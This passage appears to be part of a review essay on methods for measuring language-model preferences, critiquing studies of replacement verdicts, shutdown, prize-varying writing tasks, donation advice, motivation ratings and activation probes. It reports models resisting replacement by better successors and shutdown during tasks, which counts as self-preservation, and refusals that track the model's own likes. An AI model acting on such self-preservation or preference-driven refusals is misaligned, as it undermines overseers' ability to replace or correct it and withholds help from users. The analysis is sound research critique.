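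The harder problem is that the benchmark doesn't isolate survival. A model falls into the third group if it favours itself both as the deployed system and as the candidate, but only the deployed system risks being replaced. The candidate is arguing to be installed, which is closer to self-promotion.

Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral role in which the model is neither the deployed system nor the candidate to replace it. They report that when the candidate is much better, neutral judges recommend replacement while biased models in the deployed role still resist, as self-preservation would predict. When the improvement is small, however, the neutral judge often recommends keeping the old system. In gpt-oss-20b, the model the researchers plot in detail, the neutral and deployed roles mostly agree for small improvements, and the candidate role differs from both.

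Suppose that at a small gap, a hypothetical model recommends "keep" in 85% of cases as the deployed system, 80% as a neutral judge and 10% as the candidate. The deployed and candidate roles differ by 75 percentage points, but only five of those points come from the deployed system's bias toward staying, while the other 70 come from the candidate's bias toward being installed. Since the self-preservation rate is highest at small gaps, much of the headline figure may come from the candidate role rather than the deployed one.

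Role-play could produce both halves of this result. A model told that it is the deployed system may argue for that system as a lawyer argues for a client. Researchers could check this by having the model represent each of two rival accounting programs in turn, instead of two AI systems. If it switched sides just as often, the benchmark would be measuring the model's loyalty to an assigned role rather than its concern for itself.

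The effects of instructions are consistent with this explanation. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B had a rate of 76.6%, which fell to 48.3% with an instruction to put the company's utility ahead of its personal interests and to 32.1% with an instruction to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues interpret the remaining 32.1% as a robust objective that competes with instructions. But the model may also be imperfectly following two conflicting instructions, one to play a role and the other to accept replacement. The rate for the reasoning version of the same model fell to 3.2%.

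In a further test, the researchers gave six models a reason to replace the deployed system by telling them that it produced malicious or vulnerable code at a higher rate. The rate of self-preservation fell in three of them, including from 54.7% to 36.8% in gpt-oss-20b, and rose in the other three. A model that was weighing harms and benefits should have become more willing to accept replacement, so this is some evidence that the role itself matters, though it doesn't identify a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes the same distinction in a study of a simpler choice between "keep" and "stop". It treats choosing to keep running as a response within the benchmark that doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation objective.

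Migliarini and colleagues also tested some models under their own names, with real published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Either replacement would end its use, so a preference for its own continued operation explains the gap only if it sees the successor as a continuation of itself. Brand loyalty would explain the gap equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with lower scores than its own. Its rate of 3.7% may therefore reflect a habit of deferring rather than a careful reading of the scores.

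## Keeping the task fixed and changing what is at stake

Asking a model for a verdict on an upgrade avoids the length problem because neither answer leads to any work. Researchers can also avoid it by giving a model the same task every time and changing only what will happen if it does the task well. Suppose a model translates a passage twice, once for a prize that will feed ten people and once for a prize that will feed ten thousand. Both translations need about the same amount of text and the same skill. If judges reliably prefer the translation done for the larger prize, neither the amount of text required nor the model's skill can explain the difference.

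This design measures how well a model works instead of which option it picks. In the simplest version,

quality = ability at the task + κ × value of the outcome,

where κ (kappa) is how strongly the value of an outcome affects the model's work. Ability is the same in both versions, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves κ times the difference in value. If quality doesn't change, either the model values both outcomes equally or κ is zero. Researchers therefore have to establish first that the model prefers one of the outcomes.

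Even with this design, the prompt may hint at how hard the model should try, and the model can still write more in one version than in the other. Extra text no longer counts against one option, but it can affect the result if judges favour longer answers.

### A writing competition with different prizes

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used this design to test whether the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues derived from pairwise choices affect how models carry out a task. Mazeika and colleagues had some evidence that the rankings guide behaviour. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still only a choice, and it takes the same work whichever painting the model names.

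Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model first made thousands of choices between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of a given religion, saving people from a given country, saving animals, and enacting political policies. Rankings fitted to some of these choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest, so the stated preferences were consistent. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, ranked saving 60 people from Kenya near the top of the country list and saving one person from Russia near the bottom.

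The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, incident postmortems, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the judges chose the model's entry as the best. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models, which did not see the outcome, compared the two texts in both orders and decided by majority vote. They judged 8,400 pairs, 75 for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome.

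The researchers ran three further comparisons to check that quality could change at all. In one, they added a plea to try as hard as possible. In another, they told the model it was either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. In the last, they compared a harmful prize with no stated prize. The table gives the percentage of decided contests that the first version won.

| First version against second | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations | Average |
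|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred one | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard against no plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes did not reliably improve the work. The 95% confidence interval for the 51.2% average, meaning the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. That range is consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to the size of the plea's. These percentages exclude ties, which the judges declared in more than half of the pairs. If each tie counted as half a win, the average would be about 50.6%.

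A real but weak effect should grow as the gap in the model's ratings widens. Zhou and Ackerman found no such trend. The slope of the win rate against the gap was 0.0040 (95% confidence interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). They also repeated the essay task with written reasoning switched on, in case the prize only affected the essays when the models reasoned first, and again found no effect.

### Longer texts and better texts

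Output length affects this experiment because the judges tended to favour the longer text in a pair. Human raters tend to do the same, and their choices can train models to write longer answers. The table shows how average length changed in three of the comparisons.

| Change in the prompt | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of less preferred one | +0.3 words | +4.7 words | +1.6 words |
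| Plea to try hard added | +17.0 words | +14.4 words | +66.4 words |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | −15.0 words | −20.0 words | −24.6 words |

The plea made texts longer and the harmful prizes made them shorter, so some of the change in judged quality may be a change in length. Length isn't the whole explanation, because after adjusting for word count, Zhou and Ackerman still found deeper arguments in essays that followed a plea and more concrete action items in postmortems that did. Translations are a better check because the Chinese passage largely determines how long the English should be. Translations that followed a plea were still preferred in 61.8% of comparisons, and they were more fluent.

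For preferred outcomes, the length results agree with the judges' assessments. If models had worked harder for the outcomes they ranked highly, they would probably have written more, as they did after the plea. Only the grant abstracts grew noticeably, by under five words, and the researchers compared so many features that this difference could be due to chance.

### Were the models already doing their best?

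A prize could improve the models' work only if they weren't already writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman argue that the models had room to improve, because the plea improved their work easily. They also compared preferred outcomes directly with the prompt that the plea had beaten, and preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time.

This is a good answer, but the plea may have changed what the models thought the judges wanted rather than how hard they tried. A model that was already doing its best might still write a longer essay with rarer words when told to produce something exceptional.

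A related problem is that someone who doesn't mind extra effort will do their best for a small prize as well as a large one. In three of the four kinds of outcome, even the bottom third of the ranking consists of lives saved. A model that valued every life and didn't mind work would therefore write equally well to save one person or a thousand. Comparing the prizes with a competition that had no stated prize partly addresses this problem. Larger prizes, including the chance to save 1,000 people, brought no improvement in that comparison either.

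The models may also have doubted that a sponsor would save lives because of an essay. In an online discussion of the results, one of the researchers replied that harmful prizes in the same kind of competition did change the work, and that when models reasoned in writing, they seemed to believe the scenario much more often than they questioned it. The second reply is stronger, because the effect of the harmful prizes shows only that the models read the prompt. Safety training could make a model write worse for a harmful cause even in an obviously fictional scenario.

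All seven models had also been through post-training, which rewards good work whatever the circumstances. A commenter suggested that this could break a link between preference and effort that exists in base models. The researcher agreed that base models would be worth testing but saw no reason to expect them to be better at acting on their preferences. The study also left out the newest frontier models because of their cost.

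### Why the harmful outcomes complicate the result

Zhou and Ackerman treat the harmful prizes, like the plea, as outside cues that change how a model does the task. They chose causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, and they removed outright refusals before the judging. But if asked to rank causes, models would presumably put these near the bottom. The lower quality could therefore also be because models work less hard for outcomes they dislike.

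The results for policy outcomes are similar. When the researchers sorted all the pairs into ten groups by the size of the rating gap, the group with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. One of the researchers attributes this to the policies that the models ranked low, for which they seem to have done worse work, as they did for the harmful causes. Most models ranked a national ban on abortion at or near the bottom of the policy list. Adding the harmful causes to each model's ranking would show whether quality falls steadily as outcomes get worse or drops only where safety training applies.

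The experiment is good evidence that when two outcomes are both good, these models don't write better for the one they rank higher. It is weaker evidence for Zhou and Ackerman's further suggestion that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. A model could put the same effort into every essay and still favour some people over others whenever a user asks it to choose.

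### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested for that kind of favouritism as well as for differences in effort. They used five frontier models from two unnamed providers. Each model compared every pair of 72 entities that could receive donations and also ranked 36 of them directly. The rankings from the two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

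In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models for advice on which of two entities a user should donate to and how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities. They also told the models that success on a task would earn money for a particular entity. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday research tasks that require software tools (GAIA), and computer-security challenges (Cybench).

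| Behaviour | Models that favoured preferred entities | Size of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on two entities | 5 of 5 | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Division of $100,000 | 5 of 5 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Fewer refusals to give advice | 5 of 5 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on BoolQ | 2 of 5 | 0.55 and 0.64, but under one percentage point of accuracy |
| Success on GAIA and Cybench | 0 of 5 | No significant difference |

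Output length can't explain the advice, since naming one charity takes about as much text as naming another. But asking a model which entity it prefers is very similar to asking it which one deserves a donation. A model could answer both by judging which entity does more good. The near-perfect correlations therefore show that its judgments are consistent across conversations, but it could produce them without wanting anything for the entities.

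The refusals are more interesting because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The researchers gave each model up to 100 attempts to produce usable advice and counted how many it needed. Models needed more attempts when they liked the entities less. A refusal may be longer or shorter than an answer, but that difference is about the same for every pair, so it can't produce the pattern.

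However, controversy might explain why refusals track preferences, since a model may both rank controversial entities low and have learned to avoid controversy. Three of the models gave reasons that fit this explanation. They cited neutrality in 27 to 30% of refusals involving their least-preferred entities but in only 1 to 2% of those involving their favourites, where they nearly always called the donation a personal decision.

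BoolQ answers are always yes or no, so it is a clean test of whether stakes affect accuracy. For the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred entities to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation was 0.64 despite this tiny difference because correlation measures how regularly accuracy rises with preference, not how much. Another model had a negative correlation of −0.24, which missed the preset threshold for significance on the main set of questions but passed it on a second set.

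Even the small positive effects may not come from motivation, since the entity's name is part of the prompt and some names may distract a model from the passage more than others. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causes. They suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress preferences when a task helps the user, or that the preferences are shallow associations with little effect on behaviour.

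The GAIA and Cybench results add little. Each model attempted 16 Cybench challenges five times for each of its five favourite and five least favourite entities, which gives 400 runs per group. If a model succeeded about half the time, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly seven percentage points between the groups. An effect as small as the one on BoolQ would go undetected, as the researchers acknowledge.

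### Offers of money

Most people will work harder for money, so economists often use pay to measure effort. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, including adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small sudoku puzzles. They promised the model $0.50 for each correct answer in one prompt and told it there was no pay in another. In two more versions, they repeated these conditions but told the model it was a human participant.

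Average accuracy was 68.6% with pay and 68.1% without it. Among the "human participants", it was 68.6% in both cases. Each figure is based on 3,680 answers, so chance could explain a difference of about two percentage points. Some of the paper's p-values are greater than 1, which is impossible, but the raw accuracy figures are enough to show that pay made no noticeable difference.

The tasks left little room for a difference to appear. Every model got every addition right, and average accuracy was at least 90% on three other tasks. It was 27% on counting zeros and 25% on sudoku, probably because many of the models couldn't do these tasks reliably whatever the stakes. The study also didn't include a plea to try harder, so it doesn't show whether any wording could have raised the scores. Zhou and Ackerman turned to writing tasks partly because such a plea had not improved scores on standard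 tests of science, mathematics and coding.

Belotti and colleagues go further and argue that models have no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computation and a model is always doing its best. That is wrong for models that reason in writing, which can produce more or fewer tokens before they answer. It's also hard to reconcile with the writing competition, where a few sentences of encouragement made texts longer and better. Belotti and colleagues counted output tokens but report the effect of pay only on accuracy. Comparing token counts with and without pay would test their claim directly.

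Like the coins in Tagliabue and Dung's experiment, the $0.50 may also have been worth nothing to the models, whatever else they preferred.

### Does liking a task predict doing it well?

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks at a time, and carried out each task on its own, and GPT-4o graded the results.

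The ratings predicted behaviour to some extent. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other task. Ratings made beforehand had an average correlation of 0.33 with overall performance and 0.18 with the number of tokens in the answer. Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, and that this motivation links what they report, choose and do.

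A commenter raised this study as a challenge to Zhou and Ackerman. One of them replied that the study compares different tasks, whereas their experiment keeps the task the same and changes the outcome. According to the same reply, when a model reports how much it would like to do a task, it may in effect be predicting how well it will do.

Several of the study's details support that reply. The set includes 169 tasks that involve physical actions and 70 that a model should refuse on legal or ethical grounds. If a model gives these tasks low motivation ratings and then declines them in a sentence, motivation, quality and length will correlate even if the model has no attitude to effort. The models' ratings of their own mastery also correlated at 0.78 with their ratings of motivation, and their explanations for very low scores often included words such as "illegal" and "capable".

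A forecast can't be the whole explanation, because the models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do. In that case, they may have been repeating what people usually say. The ratings correlated at 0.47 with other people's estimates of how motivated a typical person would be.

Nahum and colleagues also ran a version that keeps the task the same. They put a sentence in front of it that promised a $1,000 reward, threatened punishment, or said that the task was probably too hard and not worth much effort. In choices between two tasks, a model picked the one with the added sentence this often:

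| Sentence added to one of the two tasks | That task chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| $1,000 reward | 81.1% |
| Punishment | 62.1% |
| Effort is futile | 12.5% |

The researchers stopped each reply before the model started the task, so these figures show only which task it picked. When models did the work, the reward and other encouraging sentences had mixed effects on quality. A threat to take money away more consistently made answers longer. Discouraging sentences reliably made the work shorter and worse, but the one about futility also told the model there was no point in trying hard. A model that follows instructions would do less for that reason alone, just as the models in the writing competition did more when the prompt asked for more.

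An imaginary reward therefore influenced what these models chose much more clearly than how well they worked. A model could easily choose the rewarded task without wanting money, because the prompt clearly marks that task as the better deal. The effect of threatening a loss is harder to explain this way, because the threat changed the length of the answer while the task stayed the same. But the model may have taken the threat to mean that the user wanted a thorough job.

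Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits on what models can do, including the collapse on Apple's puzzles, might reflect too little effort. Their results only partly support this. If the models had been holding back, encouragement should have improved their performance more consistently than it did.

### Changing who benefits

In *Social Priors*, Kumar and colleagues took the forced choice between tasks from Wang and colleagues and added a statement of who would benefit: the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. The same creative and tedious tasks appear with each beneficiary, so an aversion to tedium can't favour one beneficiary over another. Required output can't either, provided that the model doesn't expect to write more for some beneficiaries than for others.

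The researchers also tried to change the preference itself. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. The four sets of documents described the same tasks and settings, but each gave users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or simply getting the task done. The researchers then gave each copy the same preference test.

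The original model preferred tasks that helped the user over tasks that helped a third party by 1.57 points. In the copy that had read about exploitative users, the gap was 0.15, close to indifference. If these figures are on the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model, the original would choose to help the user in about 83% of otherwise equal comparisons and the retrained copy in about 54%.

Task length and difficulty are unlikely to have caused this change, because both models were given the same tasks and the four retrained copies performed about equally well on standard benchmarks. The change is therefore better evidence than a single measurement of one model, where a preference for helping the user might only reflect how the prompt presents each task. It also shows that documents about users can alter a preference without instructing the model to choose differently.

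It is less clear exactly what changed. The retrained copy also saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. It may have cared less about helping users, or cared as much as before but suspected that this user would do harm with the result. Giving it good evidence that the user was honest would help to distinguish these explanations, although in a related test a user's record of exploitative or helpful behavior barely changed how it judged their intentions. The preference results were also less clear-cut when the researchers repeated the training with OLMo, another open model.

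## What the test designs share, where they differ, and what a better test needs

Kumar and colleagues could hold the work constant because they changed only who would benefit from it. In most preference tests, that kind of control requires a tradeoff. The table compares the main designs by whether the options or conditions needed equal output, whether the model did the work, whether the researchers measured accuracy, and whether they varied the value of an outcome separately from what the model had to do or give up to get it. The last column gives the main rival explanation that each design does not rule out.

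| Test | Equal output? | Work done? | Accuracy measured? | Value varied apart from cost? | Rival explanation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-letter choices between outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues) | Yes | No | Nothing to score | Yes | Opinions that don't guide action |
| Short or long version of a task (Wang and colleagues) | Only when comparing kinds of task | Yes | No | No | Fear of mistakes, or dislike of long lists |
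| Questions and professional jobs (Wang and colleagues) | No | Questions yes, jobs only begun | No | No | Answer length, or skill |
| Task tournaments (Anthropic) | No | Usually | No | Partly, for Sonnet 5 | Length that rises with difficulty |
| Leaving a conversation (Ensign and colleagues) | Nearly, in the well-being check | Leaving had no effect | No | No | Misunderstanding, or a leading question |
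| Points against pain or deletion (Keeling and colleagues; Mikaelson and colleagues) | Yes | No work to do | Nothing to score | Yes | Role-play, or obedience to the prompt |
| Rooms of letters (Tagliabue and Dung) | No | Yes | No | Yes, in coins | Worthless coins, or confusion |
| Simulated survival (Masumori and Ikegami) | Roughly, at each step | Yes, in the simulation | Only on the safe path | Partly | Caution, or a different story |
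| Shutdown during a task (Palisade; Google DeepMind) | No | Yes | Not separately | Partly, by moving the shutdown | Finishing the task, or unclear instructions |
| Verdicts on an upgrade (Migliarini and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Only the role changes | Loyalty to an assigned role |
| One writing task, different prizes (Zhou and Ackerman) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by judges | Yes | Models that already do their best |
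| Yes-or-no questions with donations at stake (Slama and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, or names that distract |

Only the last two designs have a yes in every column, and neither lets the model choose anything. When models do choose, researchers usually equalise the output by leaving the model no work to do, which removes the confound but also any real burden on the model. When there is real work, its length varies with whatever else distinguishes the options. None of these experiments offers a choice between tasks of unequal length, measures accuracy on both, and then swaps the outcomes so that the long task leads to the outcome previously paired with the short one.

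### A choice between 20 tokens and 2,000

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would rather send a real $5 donation to a malaria charity or to a museum. One donation requires 20 tokens of work and the other requires 2,000. The work is copying rows from a table of random words at about ten tokens per row, so the short task has two rows and the long one has 200. Donations suit this test because they create no further work for the model. Offering continued operation as the outcome would work less well, since a model that keeps running may expect to keep writing.

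The researcher first assigns each task on its own, with no choice and no donation. In this invented case, the model can do both tasks, copying the short table perfectly every time and the long one perfectly in 97% of runs.

Next, the researcher offers the choice in two arrangements, with the order of the options shuffled in each. When the malaria donation requires the long task, the model picks it 30% of the time. When the museum donation requires the long task, the model picks malaria 88% of the time. These rates correspond to log-odds of −0.85 and 1.99. If *v* is how much more the model values the malaria donation and λ is the cost of each extra thousand tokens, then

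−0.85 = *v* − 1.98λ

1.99 = *v* + 1.98λ.

Adding the equations gives *v* = 0.57, and subtracting them gives λ = 0.72. With equal output, the model would pick malaria about 64% of the time. A researcher who had run only the first arrangement would have seen it pick the museum 70% of the time and concluded that it preferred the museum. With 500 trials per arrangement, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.41 to 0.74 for *v* and 0.63 to 0.80 for λ, so both exclude zero.

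The λ term could still include a fear of mistakes, because the long task has a slightly higher failure rate. The researcher can check this by adding a harder task of the same length, in which the model must write each word backwards. Suppose the model gets this task entirely right in 57% of runs, and picks the malaria donation 20% of the time when doing so requires the backwards task, down from 30% with the original long task. Accuracy has then fallen by 40 points and the log-odds of picking the donation by 0.54. At that rate, the three-point accuracy gap between the original tasks accounts for about 0.04 of the 1.42 that λ attributes to length, so fear of mistakes would be a small part of the effect. The researcher would have to switch off written reasoning or count its tokens, because the model could otherwise reason at greater length on the harder task.

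### Finding the point of indifference

Two arrangements are enough to separate value from length, but they don't show how the length penalty grows between 20 and 2,000 tokens. The penalty might rise by the same amount with every token, as in the simple choice model, or with every doubling of length, as in the formula that Wang and colleagues fit. Both versions match the invented results exactly at 2,000 tokens but give different predictions at other lengths. The table shows these predictions for the arrangement in which the malaria donation requires the longer task.

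| Length of the longer task | Picks malaria if cost rises per token | Picks malaria if cost rises per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 61% | 47% |
| 500 tokens | 56% | 40% |
| 1,000 tokens | 47% | 35% |
| 2,000 tokens | 30% | 30% |
| 4,000 tokens | 9% | 26% |

The point of indifference is the length at which the model picks each donation half the time. It is about 820 tokens if each added token counts equally against an option, and about 130 if each doubling of length does. Without testing intermediate lengths, a researcher could therefore misestimate how much work the model would do for the malaria charity by a factor of six. Measuring this point resembles measuring effort discounting in people, except that here the work changes and the payment stays fixed.

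Two more conditions test whether the effects of value and length simply add together. The researcher can make both tasks 20 tokens long, then both 2,000. If the effects add, the choice rate should be about 64% each time. If it's 64% with short tasks and 80% with long ones, no single value of *v* fits both rates, perhaps because the model takes more care over its choice when there is more work to do.

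Finally, the researcher records what the model writes after it chooses. In the first arrangement, the model picks malaria and the long task in 150 of 500 trials. Suppose it copies all 200 rows in 90 of those and stops around row 40 in the other 60. It then chose the long task in 30% of trials but finished it in only 18%. It was probably able to finish the rest, because it copied the whole table almost every time the researcher assigned it. It may have picked the long task expecting to stop early and write far fewer than 2,000 tokens. The prompt should therefore make the donation depend on finishing the chosen task, and the researcher should still report how often the model finished.

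### Why more trials won't make up for a single format

All of these estimates come from one wording of the choice. In the August 2026 study, Hung found that most differences between models' preferences were specific to the prompt format, and calculated how many formats a reliable result would need.

The five formats were a forced choice between two described situations, a prediction of the model's own forthcoming choice, a direct request for an exchange rate between outcomes, and two versions of the points game, one with penalties in numbers and one with penalties in words. Hung repeated each question five times and split the variation in scores into several parts. The part that reflects a model's own ranking of the outcomes, whatever the format, was 0.0279. The part in which a model's ranking changes with the format was 0.1963, and leftover variation between repeats was 0.3279. With *f*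 formats and *r* repeats, the reliability of a model's ranking is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/*f* + 0.3279/*fr*).

A reliability of 1 would mean that a new set of formats and repeats reproduced the ranking perfectly. Hung's design has a reliability of 0.348, and one format used once has a reliability of 0.051. Reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take about 38 formats with five repeats each.

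| Formats | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.348 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.516 | 0.549 |
| 40 | 0.680 | 0.810 | 0.830 |

Ten formats used once each are about as reliable as five formats used five times each, and they need only 10 measurements per outcome instead of 25. In the donation test, it would therefore be better to split 1,000 trials across ten versions of the prompt than to use one version for all of them. The versions need to differ in substance. In Hung's data, forced choice and self-prediction gave almost identical rankings (a correlation of 0.99), and the two points games agreed fairly well (0.86). But forced choice had a correlation of 0.01 with the numerical points game and −0.29 with the verbal one. The negative figure is less certain, because Hung had to write the favourable half of the verbal scale and can't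 fully rule out having reversed its direction.

None of the five formats made a model carry out the work it chose, so unequal work can't explain why the formats disagree, and equalising output wouldn't make them agree. Hung designed a behavioural test in which options would have costs or rewards, but didn't build it.

The formats may also measure different things. A forced choice shows which of two outcomes a model picks, while the points game shows how much of an outcome it will accept before it gives up a point. Someone can prefer tea to coffee and still give up both at the same price. Some of what Hung counts as a format effect could be a real difference in what the formats measure, and a low correlation between them doesn't show which one is wrong.

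Reliability also varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.624 for engaging work, 0.460 for repetitive work and 0.305 for shutdown. It was zero for deletion of the model's weights and for leaving a distressing conversation, meaning the analysis found no stable difference between models on those two outcomes. That doesn't show that the models are indifferent, since they could all share the same strong preference.

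A finding that most models avoid some outcome is more reliable than a finding that one model avoids it more than the others. Of the variation in ratings that was shared across models, 0.188 held across formats and 0.312 changed with the format. About 38% of the shared pattern would therefore survive a change of format, compared with 12.4% of the differences between models.

Missing answers also limit the study. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the scored questions, and every exchange rate it gave was exactly zero. Hung left it and two other models out of the main analysis. Researchers can't estimate *v* from questions a model refuses to answer, however carefully they match the lengths.

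### What still goes wrong when lengths differ sharply

Swapping the outcomes between the two tasks protects the estimate of value well against the effect of length. If the long task makes the model less likely to choose an option, that effect counts against malaria in one arrangement and against the museum in the other, so it cancels when the researcher averages the two log-odds. This works even if the effect rises unevenly with length, provided that it is the same whichever donation the long task leads to.

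Swapping which option requires the long task stops working in practice when length has a very large effect on the choice. If λ were 3 instead of 0.72, the model would pick malaria about twice in 500 trials when malaria required the long task, and about 499 times when the museum did. Its preference for malaria would be the same as before, but only a handful of trials would carry any information about it, and one or two accidental choices could reverse the estimate. Reducing the gap in length until the model sometimes picks each option in both arrangements fixes this.

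The researcher might instead pad the short option to 2,000 tokens, for example by having the model repeat a word after its answer. This equalises the output length but adds 1,980 tokens of repetitive work. Wang and colleagues found that models are more likely to avoid extra length when the work is repetitive, so the model may reject the padded option because of its padding. If the padding is more interesting, the model may choose the option for the padding.

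Models may also misjudge the length of a task before they start. If the model expects the 200 rows to take 1,000 tokens, its reluctance per expected thousand tokens is about 1.45, twice the λ the researcher calculated. The value estimate is unaffected if the model makes the same mistake in both arrangements. Asking for a length estimate in a separate conversation would help, though the model's answer may differ from whatever influences its choice. The model could instead learn the lengths by doing both tasks before choosing, but those 2,000 tokens of copying may change how it responds to the offer.

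The main limitation is that some outcomes can't be separated from the work. A researcher can pair either donation with either table. But in a test of whether a model prefers writing a business report to answering a yes-or-no question, the report is both the outcome and the work, so the researcher can't pair it with different work. A 20-token text would hardly count as a report. Researchers can compare reports of several lengths and estimate how their appeal changes, but estimating the appeal of a report with no length means extrapolating to a task that doesn't exist.

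### Is a lean toward brevity a preference?

Removing λ as a confound assumes that a model's aversion to long output isn't one of its preferences. Philosophers who work on AI disagree about what a preference requires, and their answers imply different views on whether λ reflects one.

Wang and colleagues count any stable disposition to choose some kinds of task over others as a preference, partly to avoid settling whether models are conscious or feel pleasure. On this view, a model that reliably picks the shorter of two options has a preference for shorter options, even though the habit might come from a length penalty in training. A person's taste for sugar is likewise still a preference if evolution explains it. Whatever the source of the disposition, a model that avoids long jobs will also be less useful for them.

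The definition is slightly at odds with their argument that tedium aversion isn't merely length aversion or token saving. That argument implies that either would make the result less interesting, but both would also count as preferences under the definition. The argument is better understood as a claim about which preference the model has.

Gilg and colleagues look for something more demanding, evaluative representations, which are internal states that represent how favourable an option is to the model in its current situation, not just what the option is like. A model could register that a task is long and pick the other option because training had linked the two directly, without representing the long task as worse. Its behaviour would then be more like a reflex than like the trade-off hermit crabs make between avoiding shocks and keeping their shells.

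On this more demanding view, favoring brevity could still be a preference if the model weighed length in the same overall assessment as everything else. In the donation test, the model accepts the long task more often when that task leads to the donation it prefers. This trade-off is some evidence of a shared assessment, since length alone doesn't determine the choice. It isn't conclusive, because two independent tendencies, one toward the malaria donation and one toward short tasks, could produce the same choice rates without the model combining them.

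Even an overall assessment wouldn't show that long output is unpleasant for the model. Williams distinguishes a common currency, which lets a system compare different options when it decides, from valence, the positive or negative quality of states such as pleasure and pain. Williams points out that many representations that guide decisions in people and animals are entirely separate from valence. Gilg and colleagues similarly describe evaluative representations as necessary, on some theories, for experiences that feel good or bad, but not as sufficient.

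The first view seems adequate for predicting what a model will do, and the second for asking whether its choices matter to its welfare. Either way, the researcher has to estimate λ separately. If a model accepts shutdown because the alternative is writing a long report, its choice may well express a preference for brevity, but it doesn't express one for being shut down.

### Looking inside the model

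A model's activations could help settle whether length affects how it assesses an option. Activations are the numbers that each layer produces for every token as the model processes text. Gilg and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that tracks how much a model prefers a task. They used Google's Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and drew 6,000 tasks from sources that included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful prompts.

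Each model chose which of two tasks to complete, over many pairs, and the researchers used these choices to fit a rating for every task. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's rating from a weighted sum of the model's activations as it read that task alone. On tasks outside the training set, the correlation between the probe's predictions and Gemma's ratings was 0.867. When the researchers left an entire topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlation was 0.834. The figures for Qwen were 0.943 and 0.872.

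A probe's direction can predict choices without influencing them, so the researchers tested its effect by steering. They added the direction to Gemma's activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose the same task about 1% of the time with the direction subtracted and about 99% of the time with it added. The change was 6% of the activations' average size, and a random direction of the same strength had no effect. Steering just one of the two tasks moved the choice rate by about 50 percentage points.

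Two other results limit what this shows. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99% of its choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more of them. The direction can control the choice, but Gemma can evidently choose without it. In a pilot on Qwen with ten pairs, steering at about the strength used on Gemma moved the choice rate by at most six percentage points. Strengths up to 40 times greater moved it by no more than 17 points, although the probe predicted Qwen's ratings better than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering may be less effective on Qwen because its architecture sends each token through only some of its parts. Williams regards the study as progress toward finding a common currency for decisions but notes the failure on Qwen.

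### Did the probe find value or length?

Gilg and colleagues describe no control for output length. They compared their probe with one trained on the output of a separate model that summarises text as numbers, and theirs predicted ratings better. This comparison tests whether the wording and topic of a task are enough to predict its rating, but it doesn't isolate length, because either probe could pick up how long an answer is likely to be.

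Steering doesn't rule out length either. The tasks in each pair stayed the same while Gemma's choice reversed, so their actual lengths can't have caused the reversal. But if the direction partly represents how short a task is, adding the direction could make the model represent a long task as shorter and become more likely to choose it.

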